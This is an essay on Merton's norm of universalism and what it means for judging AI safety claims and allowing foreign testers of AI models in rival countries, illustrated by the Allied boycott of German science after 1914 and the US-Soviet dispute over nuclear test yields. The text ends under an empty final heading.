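# Universalism in science and who gets to build and test AI across rival nations

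## What Merton meant by universalism and why he thought war threatens it

In the sociology of science, universalism is the principle that scientists should judge a claim by impersonal standards, whoever makes it, and that anyone competent should be free to do scientific work. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton, in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), described it as one of four norms that bind scientists and warned that war makes it harder to uphold. Sociologists use the term particularism for the opposite practice of letting a person's nationality, status or other traits affect the judgement.

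The principle matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because rival states, above all the United States and China, build AI systems and make claims about how dangerous those systems are. A safety claim is a statement about what a system can or will do that is relevant to harm, such as "this model cannot help build a weapon". People in one country have to decide whether to believe safety claims from another, and their governments decide which foreigners may build, work on or test AI systems. Merton wrote before AI existed, but he separated questions that are easy to confuse in such disputes.

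### The essay and its four norms

Merton wrote during the Second World War with Nazi Germany in mind. Storer, in his *Introduction* to the 1973 volume that reprints the essay, recalls that the destruction of "non-Aryan science" under Hitler had drawn attention to how science can lose its autonomy. Storer finds the phrase "norms of pure science" already in a paper that Merton presented in 1937. On Turner's (2007) reading, in *Merton's 'Norms' in Political and Intellectual Context*, Merton also saw science as already intensely policed and wanted to protect it from democratic demands that might clash with its ethos.

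Merton's essay examines the moral rules of scientific life rather than the methods of research. He starts from the goal of extending certified knowledge and asks what rules of conduct serve it. Nobody has written these rules down as a code, so Merton infers them from what scientists do, what they write about the scientific spirit, and what makes them indignant. He adds that scientists feel bound by the rules because they believe them to be right as well as efficient.

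Universalism comes first on Merton's list. Communism, meaning common ownership, makes findings the property of the whole scientific community, so discoverers must share them and can keep only the credit. Disinterestedness means science as an institution rewards honest work and punishes cheating, whatever a scientist's private motives. Organized skepticism requires scientists to suspend judgement until they have looked at the evidence, and to examine beliefs that churches, states or business interests would rather leave unexamined.

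### Judging claims and admitting people

Universalism itself covers two different decisions, what to believe and whom to let in.

Merton holds that scientists should test every claim against "preestablished impersonal criteria", whatever the claimant's race, nationality, religion or class. These criteria are agreement with observation and with earlier confirmed knowledge. He writes that a Nuremberg decree, one of the Nazi race laws, cannot invalidate the Haber process for making ammonia, which a chemist of Jewish birth invented, and that someone who hates the English cannot repeal the law of gravitation.

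The word "preestablished" matters as much as "impersonal". A laboratory that sets the pass mark after learning whose sample it is testing has broken the rule, even if the mark is sensible. Merton also writes that nationality is irrelevant "as such", which still allows colleagues to consider evidence about a scientist's reliability. They may reasonably check a scientist's work harder if that scientist has faked results before, but not because of nationality alone.

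Merton wants scientific careers open to talent. Science aims at more certified knowledge, and an institution that shuts people out for any reason other than incompetence loses the knowledge they would have produced. "Expediency and morality coincide," he writes. *The "Normative Structure" of Social Science* (Hillmert, 2021) concludes that Merton objects to exclusion more because it keeps science from using the best people available than because it is unjust. Merton's own example is Charles II, who reproved the Royal Society for wanting to keep out John Graunt, a tradesman who did pioneering work on population statistics, and told it to admit any more such tradesmen it found at once.

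Merton describes two pretexts for excluding people from science. The first is that outsiders are incapable of good work. Nazi writers on physics claimed that its founders were "almost exclusively" Aryans. Because this allowed for some exceptions, they also claimed that non-Aryan physics was dogmatic and formal, and therefore bad. The second pretext is that outsiders, even if capable, are enemies of the state. Merton quotes Bernhard Rust, the Nazi education minister, who insisted in 1936 that the regime had removed Marxist scholars as followers of a subversive party and not as representatives of science.

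The story about enemies is the most relevant to AI, because a government that bars foreign researchers from a laboratory will usually cite security and seldom incompetence. By Merton's rule, every such ban holds back knowledge. But he offers no way to tell whether a ban responds to a real danger or uses danger as a pretext. Rust's case was plainly a pretext, and the essay does not consider a less clear one.

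### What war does to the scientist

Merton notes that science is one institution inside a larger society, and that the two do not always fit. International conflict makes the fit worse because the surrounding society comes to define most situations in terms of national loyalty. Scientists are then expected both to judge claims without regard to where they came from and to stand with their nation against the enemy, and sometimes they cannot do both. For Merton, the structure of the situation determines which role scientists take on, and so which demand they meet, which is why the "man of science" may turn into a "man of war" and act accordingly.

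Merton's example is from 1914, when ninety-three German scientists and scholars signed a manifesto. It set off a quarrel in which German, French and English colleagues accused one another of nationalistic bias, dishonesty and incompetence. Max Planck and Fritz Haber were among those who signed, so scientific distinction did not keep people from taking sides. If Merton is right that the situation determines which role a scientist takes, then appealing to scientists to be fair-minded will achieve less than changing the situation, for instance by having both sides agree on a test before either knows the result.

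Merton thought the norm of universalism survived 1914, because people who accused enemy scientists of nationalistic bias were affirming the norm. Such bias is a fault only by the standard of universalism, and people who judge it by another standard praise it as patriotism.

Merton's argument is sound for accusations of bias, but it establishes less than he seems to want. An accuser can appeal to universalism for advantage without ever applying it at home, as long as the audience honours the norm. Many wartime accusations also have nothing to do with bias. Someone who says that a foreign scientist is a spy, or that working with the enemy will help the enemy win, is appealing to loyalty or danger and needs no view on how to judge a scientific claim. Arguments for keeping AI technology away from a rival are mostly of this sort, so Merton cannot count them as implicit acknowledgements of universalism.

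Some people openly reject the norm. In a footnote added later, Merton quotes a 1948 Soviet editorial, "Against the Bourgeois Ideology of Cosmopolitanism", which dismissed supranational science as a fiction and declared that science is "national in form and class in content". The editorial used "cosmopolitan" as an insult and condemned scientists for having too little national character, which can hardly reaffirm universalism.

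Merton answers the Soviet editorial differently, writing that it confuses two issues. A country's culture may well lead its scientists towards some problems and away from others, as observers have long known, but national taste does not determine whether their results are valid.

The distinction applies quite well to AI. One government may care most about whether a model helps people make biological weapons, another about whether it produces political content that the law forbids. These priorities can differ between countries, but whether the model gave the forbidden answer in forty trials out of a hundred does not depend on the nationality of the person counting. The distinction is harder to apply to the word "safe", which combines a choice of harms with a set of results. Two countries could agree on every result and still disagree about whether the model is safe, without either being guilty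 of particularism.

The footnote ends with a prediction that universalistic criteria settle competing claims "sooner or later". Physicists may be able to wait for a theory to be settled that way, but a government that has to decide this month whether to allow a foreign model into its hospitals cannot. It also needs someone who is in a position to test the model.

### What universalism leaves out

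Neither the rule on claims nor the rule on careers requires scientists to publish. That duty comes from a separate norm, which Merton calls communism, and he treats secrecy as its opposite. He mentions Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist who left important discoveries unpublished. Others admired his talent but disapproved of his silence, even though he had no ulterior motive. A secretive laboratory can therefore be fully universalist, judging foreign papers fairly while sharing none of its own findings with foreigners.

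| What someone does | Which norm it breaks |
| --- | --- |
| A reviewer rejects a result because a rival country's laboratory produced it | Universalism (judging claims) |
| A laboratory turns away a competent researcher over citizenship | Universalism (careers) |
| A company keeps an important finding to itself | Communism |
| A state refuses to sell computer chips to a rival | Neither, directly |

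The last row needs the word "directly" because people without equipment cannot do much research, however open the careers are on paper.

Of the two norms, communism comes closer to covering the means of building things. Merton thought it incompatible with treating technology as private property, and he cites an 1897 American court decision that let an inventor withhold knowledge of an invention from the public. On his view, then, the duty to share covers knowledge of how a machine works, but not the machine itself. Nothing in the essay obliges one country to supply another with laboratories, chips or trained staff. This division is hard to apply to AI models. A model consists mainly of parameters, or weights, a very large set of numbers that its developer produces by training it. The file containing them is both the result of the research and the working product, and anyone with a copy and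 enough computing power can run it.

### When only some people can check

Merton believed that fraud was very rare in science because scientists know that other experts can test their results, not because of their character. He thought physicians and lawyers face more temptation because their clients mostly cannot check what they are told. Merton wrote that people begin to abuse expert authority when control by qualified peers breaks down.

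With many AI models, outside experts are in the position of Merton's laymen. The basic tool for checking a safety claim is an evaluation, a structured test of a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards. Who can run one depends on how the developer releases the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and, with enough computing power, test it on their own machines. Outsiders test a closed model by sending requests to the developer's service, on the developer's terms. Most frontier models, the most capable at a given time, are closed.

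Merton would have recognized the case for openness in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Public weights let outsiders inspect a model and find its weaknesses in ways that closed release does not allow, and the document cites scholarship holding that evaluations are more credible when many developers can review them. For a closed model, the nearest substitute is an audit, in which someone other than the developer checks the developer's claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concentrates on closed models, includes "deep, secure access to non-public information" in its definition of auditing. Without that access, an auditor can test only what the public sees and has to trust the developer about the rest.

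Universalism depends partly on communism here, because outsiders can't check a claim impartially if the evidence isn't shared. Suppose an American company and a Chinese company each announce that their closed model cannot help anyone design a pathogen, and neither lets outsiders test it. Under universalism, outsiders should not regard either claim as established. Those who believe the domestic company but doubt the foreign one break this rule, while those who follow it by doubting both still don't know whether either claim is true.

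Suppose the American company admits American testers but turns Chinese ones away. Even if the testers apply impersonal criteria, no one in Beijing can repeat their tests. Officials there who withhold belief may be practicing organized skepticism, though officials in Washington will see prejudice against an American result. Whether nationality changed how people judged the claim is a separate question from whether it changed who could check it, and a country can be at fault on one but not the other.

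Some governments have arranged access for their own testers. In the United States, the tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. According to SSTI, an American organisation that follows science policy, CAISI's tasks include making voluntary agreements with AI developers and running unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks. In 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under which CAISI evaluates their models before release. A testing body without such an agreement has to wait for the public version and use it like any other customer.

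### Objections

Sociologists who studied working scientists found a good deal of particularism. Mitroff (1974), in *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists*, followed forty-two prestigious scientists over three and a half years as they studied the rocks that the Apollo missions brought back. He proposed a set of counter-norms to stand beside Merton's. Universalism rests on the impersonal character of science, and Mitroff argued that an opposing norm rests on its personal character and that science seems to need both. According to Mulkay's *Norms and ideology in science* (1976), scientists pick out the work of colleagues they have come to regard as reliable, rather than reading every report on their topic impersonally. They think this is proper because it saves effort and gives more weight to people with better judgement.

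Merton's account plainly needs Mitroff's correction as a description of scientists, though Merton was not far from Mitroff, having himself written about conflicting pairs of norms in social institutions. Universalism holds up better as a rule. A scientist who reads trusted colleagues first is choosing how to use their time, but the finding still has to agree with observation, and a stranger can earn the same trust by being right a few times. Nationality is a worse guide because a scientist cannot change it by doing good work. The counter-norm has more force where outsiders cannot check a finding, because reputation is then nearly all they have to go on.

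Mulkay thought that Mitroff had conceded too much. He argued that a norm governs an institution only if people gain by conforming to it, and he found no sign that scientists gain this way. Research papers follow an impersonal style that hides how the author behaved, so colleagues can't reward good conduct. They instead reward results they can use. In his view, both the norms and the counter-norms are a stock of phrases that scientists choose from according to their interests.

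Mulkay's best example is the discovery of pulsars, stars that send out regular radio pulses. When radio astronomers at Cambridge published the first paper on them in 1968, rival groups complained that the Cambridge group had delayed publication, released too little data and held back science. The Cambridge group replied that they had needed time to check the results, that a young research student's first achievement deserved protection, and that the press would have misrepresented the news. Six years later two of them received a Nobel Prize, partly for the discovery. Mulkay notes that the principles that prevailed were those of the people who controlled the information. A company that holds the only copy of a model has the same advantage when it argues about disclosure.

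Mulkay also objects to universalism in particular. He argues that saying physicists use universalistic criteria only means that they apply the technical standards current in their own research network, so the word "universalism" adds nothing once those standards are spelled out. He is right that the norm supplies no standards of its own, but a technical standard does not determine whom to apply it to. Two laboratories can agree on every detail of a test, and one can still demand three repetitions from foreigners and only one from friends. Universalism forbids that unequal treatment, which the test protocol may well not address.

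One reply to the charge that Merton's norms are mostly rhetoric is that they prescribe how scientists should behave rather than describe how they do. *Merton Redux* (2026), in Issues in Science and Technology, interprets them as a prescription for protecting research from an authoritarian state, written after Merton had watched the Nazi Party take over the German universities. Hillmert finds that social scientists increasingly accept the norms as a point of reference but practise them unevenly. If the norms are prescriptions, evidence that scientists breach them does not refute them. But someone still has to show that following them produces better knowledge, and Merton offered the tie between science and a democratic order only as a "provisional assumption".

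The American philosopher Sandra Harding raised a different worry, about who decides what counts as impersonal. In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993), she argues that scientific method, as researchers actually apply it, removes only the values that accepted critics disagree about. Assumptions they all share go unnoticed and pass into the results. If a research community excludes women and African Americans, and the wider society ranks people by sex and race, the community's members are unlikely to spot sexist and racist assumptions in their own work. More rigorous testing will not help much, because the assumptions enter earlier, when researchers choose a problem and define its terms. Her remedy, which she calls "strong objectivity", is to examine the researchers as critically as what they study, starting from the lives of people the community has pushed to the margins.

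According to Times Higher Education's *Disputed grounds for knowledge*, the philosopher Susan Haack accepts that a slave may have real insight into the relation of master and slave, but questions what that has to do with particle physics. Merton (1972), in *Insiders and Outsiders*, had earlier rejected the doctrine that belonging to a group gives privileged access to some kinds of knowledge, and he listed nationality among the memberships on which people base such claims. Everyone belongs to many groups at once, so a doctrine based on only one of them is unstable.

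Merton's answer does not really apply to Harding, however. She denies that only women can produce feminist knowledge, and she keeps objectivity as an ideal because she thinks might should not make right in knowledge any more than in ethics. Her objection strengthens Merton's rule on careers. He wanted competent outsiders let in because they would add to knowledge, and if Harding is right, they will also catch mistakes that the insiders share. Haack's question has less force for AI safety than for particle physics, because whoever designs a safety evaluation has to choose which harms to look for, which languages to ask in and what to count as a refusal. Testers who all come from one country may make the same choices without noticing, and repeating the test will not reveal this to them.

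## The boycott of German science after 1914

Merton took the quarrel over the 1914 manifesto as a sign that scientists still honoured universalism. The quarrel outlasted the war. Until 1926, scientists from the Allied countries (Britain, France, the United States and their partners) kept colleagues from the Central Powers (Germany, Austria-Hungary, Bulgaria and the Ottoman Empire, and the states that succeeded them) out of the main international scientific bodies and many conferences. Economists have used the episode to measure what scientists lose when politics cuts them off from foreign research.

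### From the manifesto to the boycott

German newspapers printed *The Manifesto of the Ninety-Three* (Wilamowitz, 1914) on 4 October 1914, two months into the war. It denied six charges against Germany, none of them about science, including that Germany had caused the war and that its troops had behaved brutally in Louvain, a Belgian university town. The signatories included Wilhelm Röntgen, who discovered X-rays, and the mathematician Felix Klein. Few signatories can have known at first hand what soldiers had done in Belgium, but they pledged their names and honour and asked foreign colleagues to believe them. By Merton's standard this was a bad argument, whether or not the denials were true, because it rested on who was making them. Some signatories had not read the text. The New York Times reported in 1921 that sixty of the seventy-six still alive felt some regret.

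Foreign scholars disagreed about whom to blame. In *Reply to the German Professors by British Scholars*, more than a hundred signatories professed "a real and deep admiration for German scholarship and science". They suspected that the German government was hiding the truth from its professors, and hoped the professors would obtain the full diplomatic correspondence and judge for themselves. William Ramsay, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, signed this reply. But in a letter to the journal Nature in October 1914, he wrote that the Germans' ideal was "to secure world supremacy for their race", and he proposed "restrictions of the Teutons" after the war. He wanted to restrict a whole nation, although only ninety-three people had signed the manifesto. The Kulturbund, a league of German scholars and artists, answered the British professors that even truth-loving people on opposite sides of the war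 could no longer understand each other.

Allied scientific societies started expelling members before the war ended. *International Knowledge Flows* (Iaria and Waldinger, 2015) reports that the American, British and French chemical societies removed eminent German chemists, including the Nobel laureates Adolf von Baeyer and Richard Willstätter. The secretaries of the French Académie des Sciences urged the Royal Society in London to cut every link. In October 1918 Allied scientists met at the Royal Society and declared that they would have no personal dealings with scientists from the Central Powers until those countries were fit to rejoin "the concert of civilized nations".

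At a second meeting, in Brussels, delegates from twelve Allied countries founded the International Research Council to run international science. Its statutes excluded the Central Powers. Each country's votes depended on its population, including that of its colonies, which gave Britain, France and the United States control. Neutral countries disliked the arrangement but joined because they feared isolation. In 1922 Sweden proposed inviting the excluded countries, but the Allied majority voted against it.

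The ban weakened with time, keeping Germans out of every international conference in 1919, about 85 per cent of conferences in 1920 and about half in 1924 and 1925. No German mathematician attended the international congresses of 1920 and 1924. The Solvay Conferences, small meetings for leading physicists, invited only one German in those years, Albert Einstein, and in 1924 he declined because the organisers had invited none of his German colleagues. In June 1926, as relations between the governments improved, the Council invited Germany, Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria to join. The German academies refused, but the boycott was over in practice, and 106 German mathematicians attended the 1928 congress in Bologna.

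The declaration of 1918 concerned dealings with German scientists and did not require anyone to reject their results. The boycott therefore broke Merton's rule about admitting people to science but, at least on paper, not his rule about judging claims. The Allies' motive was to punish, which matches neither of the pretexts for exclusion that Merton described. German scientists had won more than 40 per cent of the pre-war Nobel prizes in physics and chemistry, so nobody could seriously call them incompetent, and once the fighting stopped the Allies were not mainly guarding secrets.

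The boycott excluded scientists for being German, whereas punishing conduct alone would have required the Allies to judge individuals on both sides. There was a case for punishing some Germans. Fritz Haber had led Germany's work on poison gas, and the signatories of the manifesto had excused the killing of Belgian civilians. But young Germans who had signed nothing and built no weapons were also barred from conferences, while Victor Grignard, who had led the gas work in France, faced no boycott.

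### How far the two camps lost touch

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) set out to measure the damage in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*. To find out which country each scientist worked in, which journals of the time seldom printed, they digitised the 1900 and 1914 editions of *Minerva*, a handbook listing the world's university teachers. This gave them more than 60,000 entries. They matched the names to papers published in 160 leading journals up to 1930, and to the references in those papers. They also collected Nobel Prize nominations and the text of more than 2.5 million American patents.

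Harvard's librarians had stamped each journal issue on arrival, so the economists could measure the delays. Before the war, a German journal of analytical chemistry took about 26 days to reach Harvard. It took about 500 days in 1917 and about 100 between 1921 and 1923. The delivery time for the British journal Nature rose from 10 days to 27. A German physics journal reached the University of Heidelberg with far less delay than it reached Harvard, so German publishers were not the main cause.

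To see whether scientists lost touch with each other's work, Iaria and colleagues sorted each paper's references to research from the previous five years into three groups: those from the author's own country, from other countries in the same camp, and from the enemy camp. After 1914, the share from the enemy camp fell by 0.22 relative to the home share, which they describe as a decline of about 85 per cent. The share from friendly foreign countries fell by 0.07.

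The economists calculated the 85 per cent fall by taking the change in the gap between the enemy share and the home share of citations, then dividing it by the pre-war enemy share. A rise in home citations therefore also counts towards the fall, so the figure does not mean that 85 per cent of citations to enemy work vanished. This is also why the fall for the most-cited 1 per cent of research can be 131 per cent. The drop was still large, and the enemy share remained 0.19 down, by the same measure, in the years after the boycott ended.

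The economists also compared the titles of papers, a measure that does not depend on citing habits. They used latent semantic analysis, which uses a large set of texts to identify words that occur in similar contexts. It can rate a title containing "manifold" as close to one containing "topology" even if they share no words. For each paper they found the most similar recent title from home and from the enemy camp. Similarity to enemy titles fell by 0.47 standard deviations relative to home titles as the two camps began to work on different things, and it did not return to its pre-war level until 1930. Leaving out chemistry, the field most involved in weapons, hardly changed the result, so military research is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

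In the published study, papers from neutral countries showed no comparable change. This would be a useful check, since neutrals could still deal with both sides. But the result is not very secure, because Iaria and Waldinger had used a different measure in the 2015 draft and found neutral authors citing both camps less.

### Ignorance or prejudice

A list of references does not show why British scientists failed to cite a German paper. They may not have seen it, which is a loss of access, or they may have seen it and refused to give a German the credit, which is particularism.

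Iaria and Waldinger used citations to pre-war enemy papers to test whether scientists cited less new enemy work because they wanted to punish the enemy or because they had less access to it. The pre-war papers were already on library shelves, so late journals and closed conferences did not affect them, but an author could refuse to cite them as easily as new ones. In the draft, the penalty against new enemy papers (how much less likely authors were to cite one than a paper from their own camp) rose by 141 per cent in papers from the Central countries in the first years of the boycott, and by 78 per cent in Allied papers. Citations to pre-war enemy papers showed no such dip in either camp. Iaria and Waldinger conclude that discrimination did not drive the fall in citations to new enemy work.

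Iaria and colleagues keep this finding in the published version and test it more thoroughly. They tracked citations to foreign work from each year or group of years between 1903 and 1913, and found that none fell after 1914. They also expected resentment to have been worst among chemists, because of poison gas, but the fall in citations to recent work was much the same when they excluded chemists. They write that ignorance of new foreign work "predominantly" explains the changes, which is a little more careful than the draft's wording and leaves some room for hostility as a cause.

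This is good evidence but incomplete, because pre-war papers were often foundational, and an author might feel obliged to cite them while ignoring a new paper by somebody who had just worked for the enemy's army. A scientist who refused on principle to read German journals would also appear in the data as someone who did not know the work. Still, if prejudice had commonly affected citation, it should have affected some citations of the older papers too. Scientists who publicly called each other barbarians seem to have kept crediting each other's results when they knew of them.

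So nationality affected which claims reached scientists much more than how they judged those claims. By 1932, when the draft's data end, German work from the early boycott years had reached Allied authors, but some Allied work from the same years had apparently never reached the Central camp.

### What it cost

Divergence might have been harmless, or even useful, if each camp had explored something the other neglected. To test whether it did harm, Iaria and colleagues counted the yearly output, from 1905 to 1930, of 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914. They compared fields that had relied on the best research from the enemy camp with fields that had relied on the best from home. If losing access did harm, output in the first group should have fallen relative to the second after 1914.

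American biochemistry and biology illustrate the comparison. Germany led the world in biochemistry, and before the war 32 per cent of American biochemists' citations to top research went to the future enemy camp, compared with 6 per cent for American biologists. Both groups lived in the same country during the war. The economists estimated the effect from all fields and countries together, then calculated what it implies for a gap in reliance like this one.

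| Yearly output per scientist | Estimated change after 1914, US biochemists relative to US biologists |
| --- | --- |
| Papers in leading journals | 0.15 fewer, a fall of 33 per cent |
| Chance of a paper that led to a Nobel nomination | down by 0.001, from about 0.001 |
| New scientific words in titles | down by 0.07 standard deviations |
| New words that later appeared in patents | down by 0.05 standard deviations |

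For Italian physicists, who had depended on enemy research more than almost anyone, the implied fall in papers was 55 per cent.

The measures below the first row are meant to capture quality, since citation counts were useless in a period when citation practices had broken down. For each Nobel nominee, the economists treated the most-cited paper from before the last nomination as the work that earned it. They estimate that the chance of writing such a paper fell almost to zero, but the sample has only 234 nominees, so a few careers could change the figure. They also used new words as a proxy for new concepts and, to link science with technology, counted how often each word appeared in patents granted fifteen to thirty years after the paper. "Magnetron", which an American physicist introduced in a title in 1923, later appeared in 997 patents, including early ones for microwave cooking.

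The best research mattered most for productivity. Iaria and colleagues ranked papers by all the citations they have received up to the present. For each percentage point of a field's pre-war citations that went to top enemy work instead of top home work, yearly output fell by about 0.017 standard deviations when "top" meant the top 1 per cent of papers, 0.008 when it meant the top 3 per cent and 0.004 when it meant the top 5 per cent. The first effect is about twice the second, but the ratio shrank to about one and a half in their strictest test, which allowed every field in each camp to have its own good and bad years.

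In absolute terms, scientists above the median productivity for their field also lost five to fifteen times as much output as those below it. But they had produced more before the war, and the less productive half lost a larger share of its pre-war output.

The war itself could also explain the decline, since it killed students and took professors away from their laboratories. To rule this out, Iaria and colleagues controlled for deaths and combat in each country, searched more than 6,500 obituaries to check whether the scientists who had relied on foreign work died more often, and repeated the analysis without chemists. They also looked at fields within the United States alone, where there was no fighting. The decline held up in all these checks. The evidence for a difference between enemy and friendly foreign research is weaker. Scientists who had relied on top work from friendly countries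 seem to have lost about half as much, and with the 1 per cent cut-off the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

The boycott's share of the damage is harder to determine, because output dropped soon after 1914, years before anyone had organised a boycott, and the main estimates treat the whole period from then until 1930 as one. The affected scientists had not caught up by 1930, although by 1927 German journals were reaching Harvard almost as fast as before the war. Perhaps a field that misses ten years of the best foreign work takes a long time to recover. But the study is evidence about losing access through war and boycott together, and a peacetime boycott alone might well do less damage.

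### Journals then, models now

In an article for the London School of Economics, the three economists compared the boycott with measures the Trump administration was then considering to keep Chinese citizens out of sensitive research in the United States. They warned of long-run harm to science and technology and stressed that the boycott had hurt scientists on both sides.

The study's warning about costs is fair, but the American officials were worried about espionage, and the study doesn't estimate what a country gains by keeping something from a rival. A government that wants to slow a rival's AI industry would also count some of the loss as a success. Persuading that government would require evidence that its own side loses more than it gains, which is a stronger claim than that both sides lose.

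In 1917 a chemist at Harvard waited more than a year for a German journal, but an AI researcher in Boston can now read a paper from Beijing the day it appears online. Iaria and colleagues accept that the internet has made papers easy to get. They think the main difficulty now is finding the frontier research among millions of papers, and that personal contact with the people doing that research helps most. A conference ban like the one that provoked a counter-boycott in AI in March 2026 would therefore do harm mostly by reducing personal contact, and would probably do less harm than a ban did in 1920.

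AI models and chips are more like the journals of 1917. Chips have to be shipped, and a government can stop them at the border. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, even when papers about it circulate abroad. Closed models are in one respect harder to study than the journals were. A chemist whose journal arrived late could still read all of it, but a developer may withdraw a closed model before any foreign tester has examined it properly.

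The result about the top 1 per cent concerns how scientists produce new research. Checking somebody else's claim is a different job, so the result does not carry over directly to frontier AI models. A biochemist who lost access to the best German papers could still use the second-best, or good British ones. Someone who wants to know whether a particular model will help build a weapon needs access to that model, and no other model can substitute for it.

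## How American and Soviet scientists settled the size of nuclear tests

An underground nuclear test is easier to check from abroad than a closed AI model, because the explosion shakes the ground in other countries. Even so, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed for more than a decade about how large Soviet tests were. The Soviet government said its tests stayed within a treaty limit, but for most of the 1980s the American government said they probably exceeded it. The accusation faded after each country measured one of the other's explosions on site, and in 1990 the US Senate approved the treaty.

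### The limit

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It capped the yield (energy released) of underground weapons tests at 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow before his Secretary of Defense insisted on at least 150. Seismologists could have monitored any of these limits from outside the Soviet Union, so the higher figure probably had more to do with the needs of American weapons designers than with monitoring.

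Once the two countries had ratified the treaty, its protocol required them to exchange geological data and the yields of two tests from each distinct testing area. President Carter did not press for ratification because he wanted a complete test ban. The Reagan administration opposed further limits on testing and complained that nobody could measure Soviet tests accurately enough, a worry that some senators shared. Both countries said they would observe the limit anyway, starting in 1976. The United States was refusing to ratify for lack of good measurements, but its refusal held back data that would have improved them. The data might not have satisfied everyone, though, because the treaty gave neither side a way to check the yields that the other reported, as the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress.

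### Why the rock matters

Seismologists estimate yield in two steps. First they measure the P waves, compression waves that travel through the Earth and usually reach a recording station first. They take the largest swing in the first few seconds (A) and the duration of one wave cycle (T), and calculate a magnitude as log(A/T) plus a correction for distance. They then average the results from many stations. The scale is logarithmic, so an increase of one unit means waves ten times as large.

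In the second step they convert the magnitude into a yield, using a formula based on earlier explosions of known yield. American seismologists knew the yields of explosions in Nevada and in the Sahara, where France had tested, but of none in the Soviet Union. The rock deep under Nevada is hot and perhaps partly molten, so it absorbs much of the waves' energy. Under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, the rock is old, cold and solid, and carries the waves well. The same bomb therefore registers a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan. The US government had seen this problem in 1965, when it exploded an 80-kiloton device under an Alaskan island and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

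Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a formula for each site, with the yield Y in kilotons:

Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Suppose that a Soviet test registers magnitude 6.1. By the Nevada formula, log Y is (6.1 − 3.92) / 0.81, or 2.69, which makes the yield about 490 kilotons. By the Semipalatinsk formula, log Y is (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75, or 2.20, which makes it about 160 kilotons. The same seismogram can indicate a flagrant violation or a test near the limit, depending on the formula. Even the right formula leaves some doubt, since the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives a slightly different one for the Soviet site, 4.45 + 0.77 log Y, which puts the same test at about 140 kilotons, just under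 the treaty limit.

Seismologists fitted the Semipalatinsk formula only later. In the 1970s and 1980s American analysts subtracted a correction from each Soviet magnitude and then used the Nevada formula. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, report that the US government chose a correction of 0.2 in 1977, although the evidence at the time pointed to at least 0.40. Their own estimate for Semipalatinsk was 0.45. The government's own constants were secret, but the published Nevada formula shows how much the choice mattered:

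| Correction subtracted from a magnitude of 6.1 | Estimated yield |
| --- | --- |
| None | 490 kilotons |
| 0.2 (the government's choice in 1977) | 280 kilotons |
| 0.40 (the least that the evidence supported) | 160 kilotons |
| 0.45 (Evernden and Marsh) | 140 kilotons |

Halving the correction was enough to make a test near the limit look almost twice as large as the treaty allowed.

### The accusation

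From April 1976, the Air Force office that monitored foreign tests reported Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested in private, and the Soviet government strongly rejected the charge. In 1977 the office's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction, but it recommended one only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet explosion.

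A military planner may reasonably prefer to overrate an enemy's bombs rather than underrate them. But deliberately high estimates are a poor basis for an accusation, because an analyst who uses them will find violations among tests that are close to the limit. From 1981 to 1990 the executive branch repeatedly used these estimates to accuse the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

Supporters of the charge thought the correction was political. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that Carter had introduced the correction to avoid confronting Moscow, and that it had reduced the estimates for tests that had earlier looked like 300 kilotons. The foundation also noted that analysts can compare tests at one site very accurately, and that most of the suspicious ones came from a single area in Kazakhstan. But such comparisons only show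 which of two explosions was larger. To determine the size of either, an analyst needs at least one explosion of known yield or a measurement that the local rock does not distort.

Evernden and Marsh used a measurement of the second kind, based on Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface. The hot rock under Nevada hardly weakens the slow Rayleigh waves that seismologists use to estimate yields. For 33 Soviet explosions, the yields estimated from uncorrected P waves were three to four times as large as those estimated from Rayleigh waves. The two sets of estimates agreed once Evernden and Marsh subtracted 0.45 from the P-wave magnitudes at Semipalatinsk and 0.35 at Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet test site in the Arctic. A separate method, based on how long P waves take to arrive, also gave about 0.45 for Semipalatinsk. It relied on arrival times that Soviet seismologists had been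 publishing in their bulletins for decades, so their openness in routine science helped to defend the Soviet Union against a charge of cheating.

Even with the larger correction, several big tests after 1978 averaged an estimated 175 kilotons, which was above the limit. Evernden and Marsh thought that some of these tests might really have exceeded the limit slightly, that the correction might still be a little too small, or that the local rock or the formula might have thrown the estimates off somewhat.

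The Office of Technology Assessment examined both countries' tests. Of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974, about ten had a best estimate above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed it. This is expected when a country often tests at the limit, because random error will put about half of the estimates for those tests above it. The office reported that statistical studies had found the Soviet record consistent with compliance. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, did one of the first of these studies and told the Senate its conclusion in 1987.

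Some of the best evidence for the Soviet claim came from Americans, including people whose job was to build weapons against the Soviet Union. Merton feared that conflict would turn the man of science into a man of war. But many American seismologists continued to act as scientists while their government was making the accusation, perhaps because they already had data and methods that did not depend on trusting Moscow.

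### What the uncertainty meant

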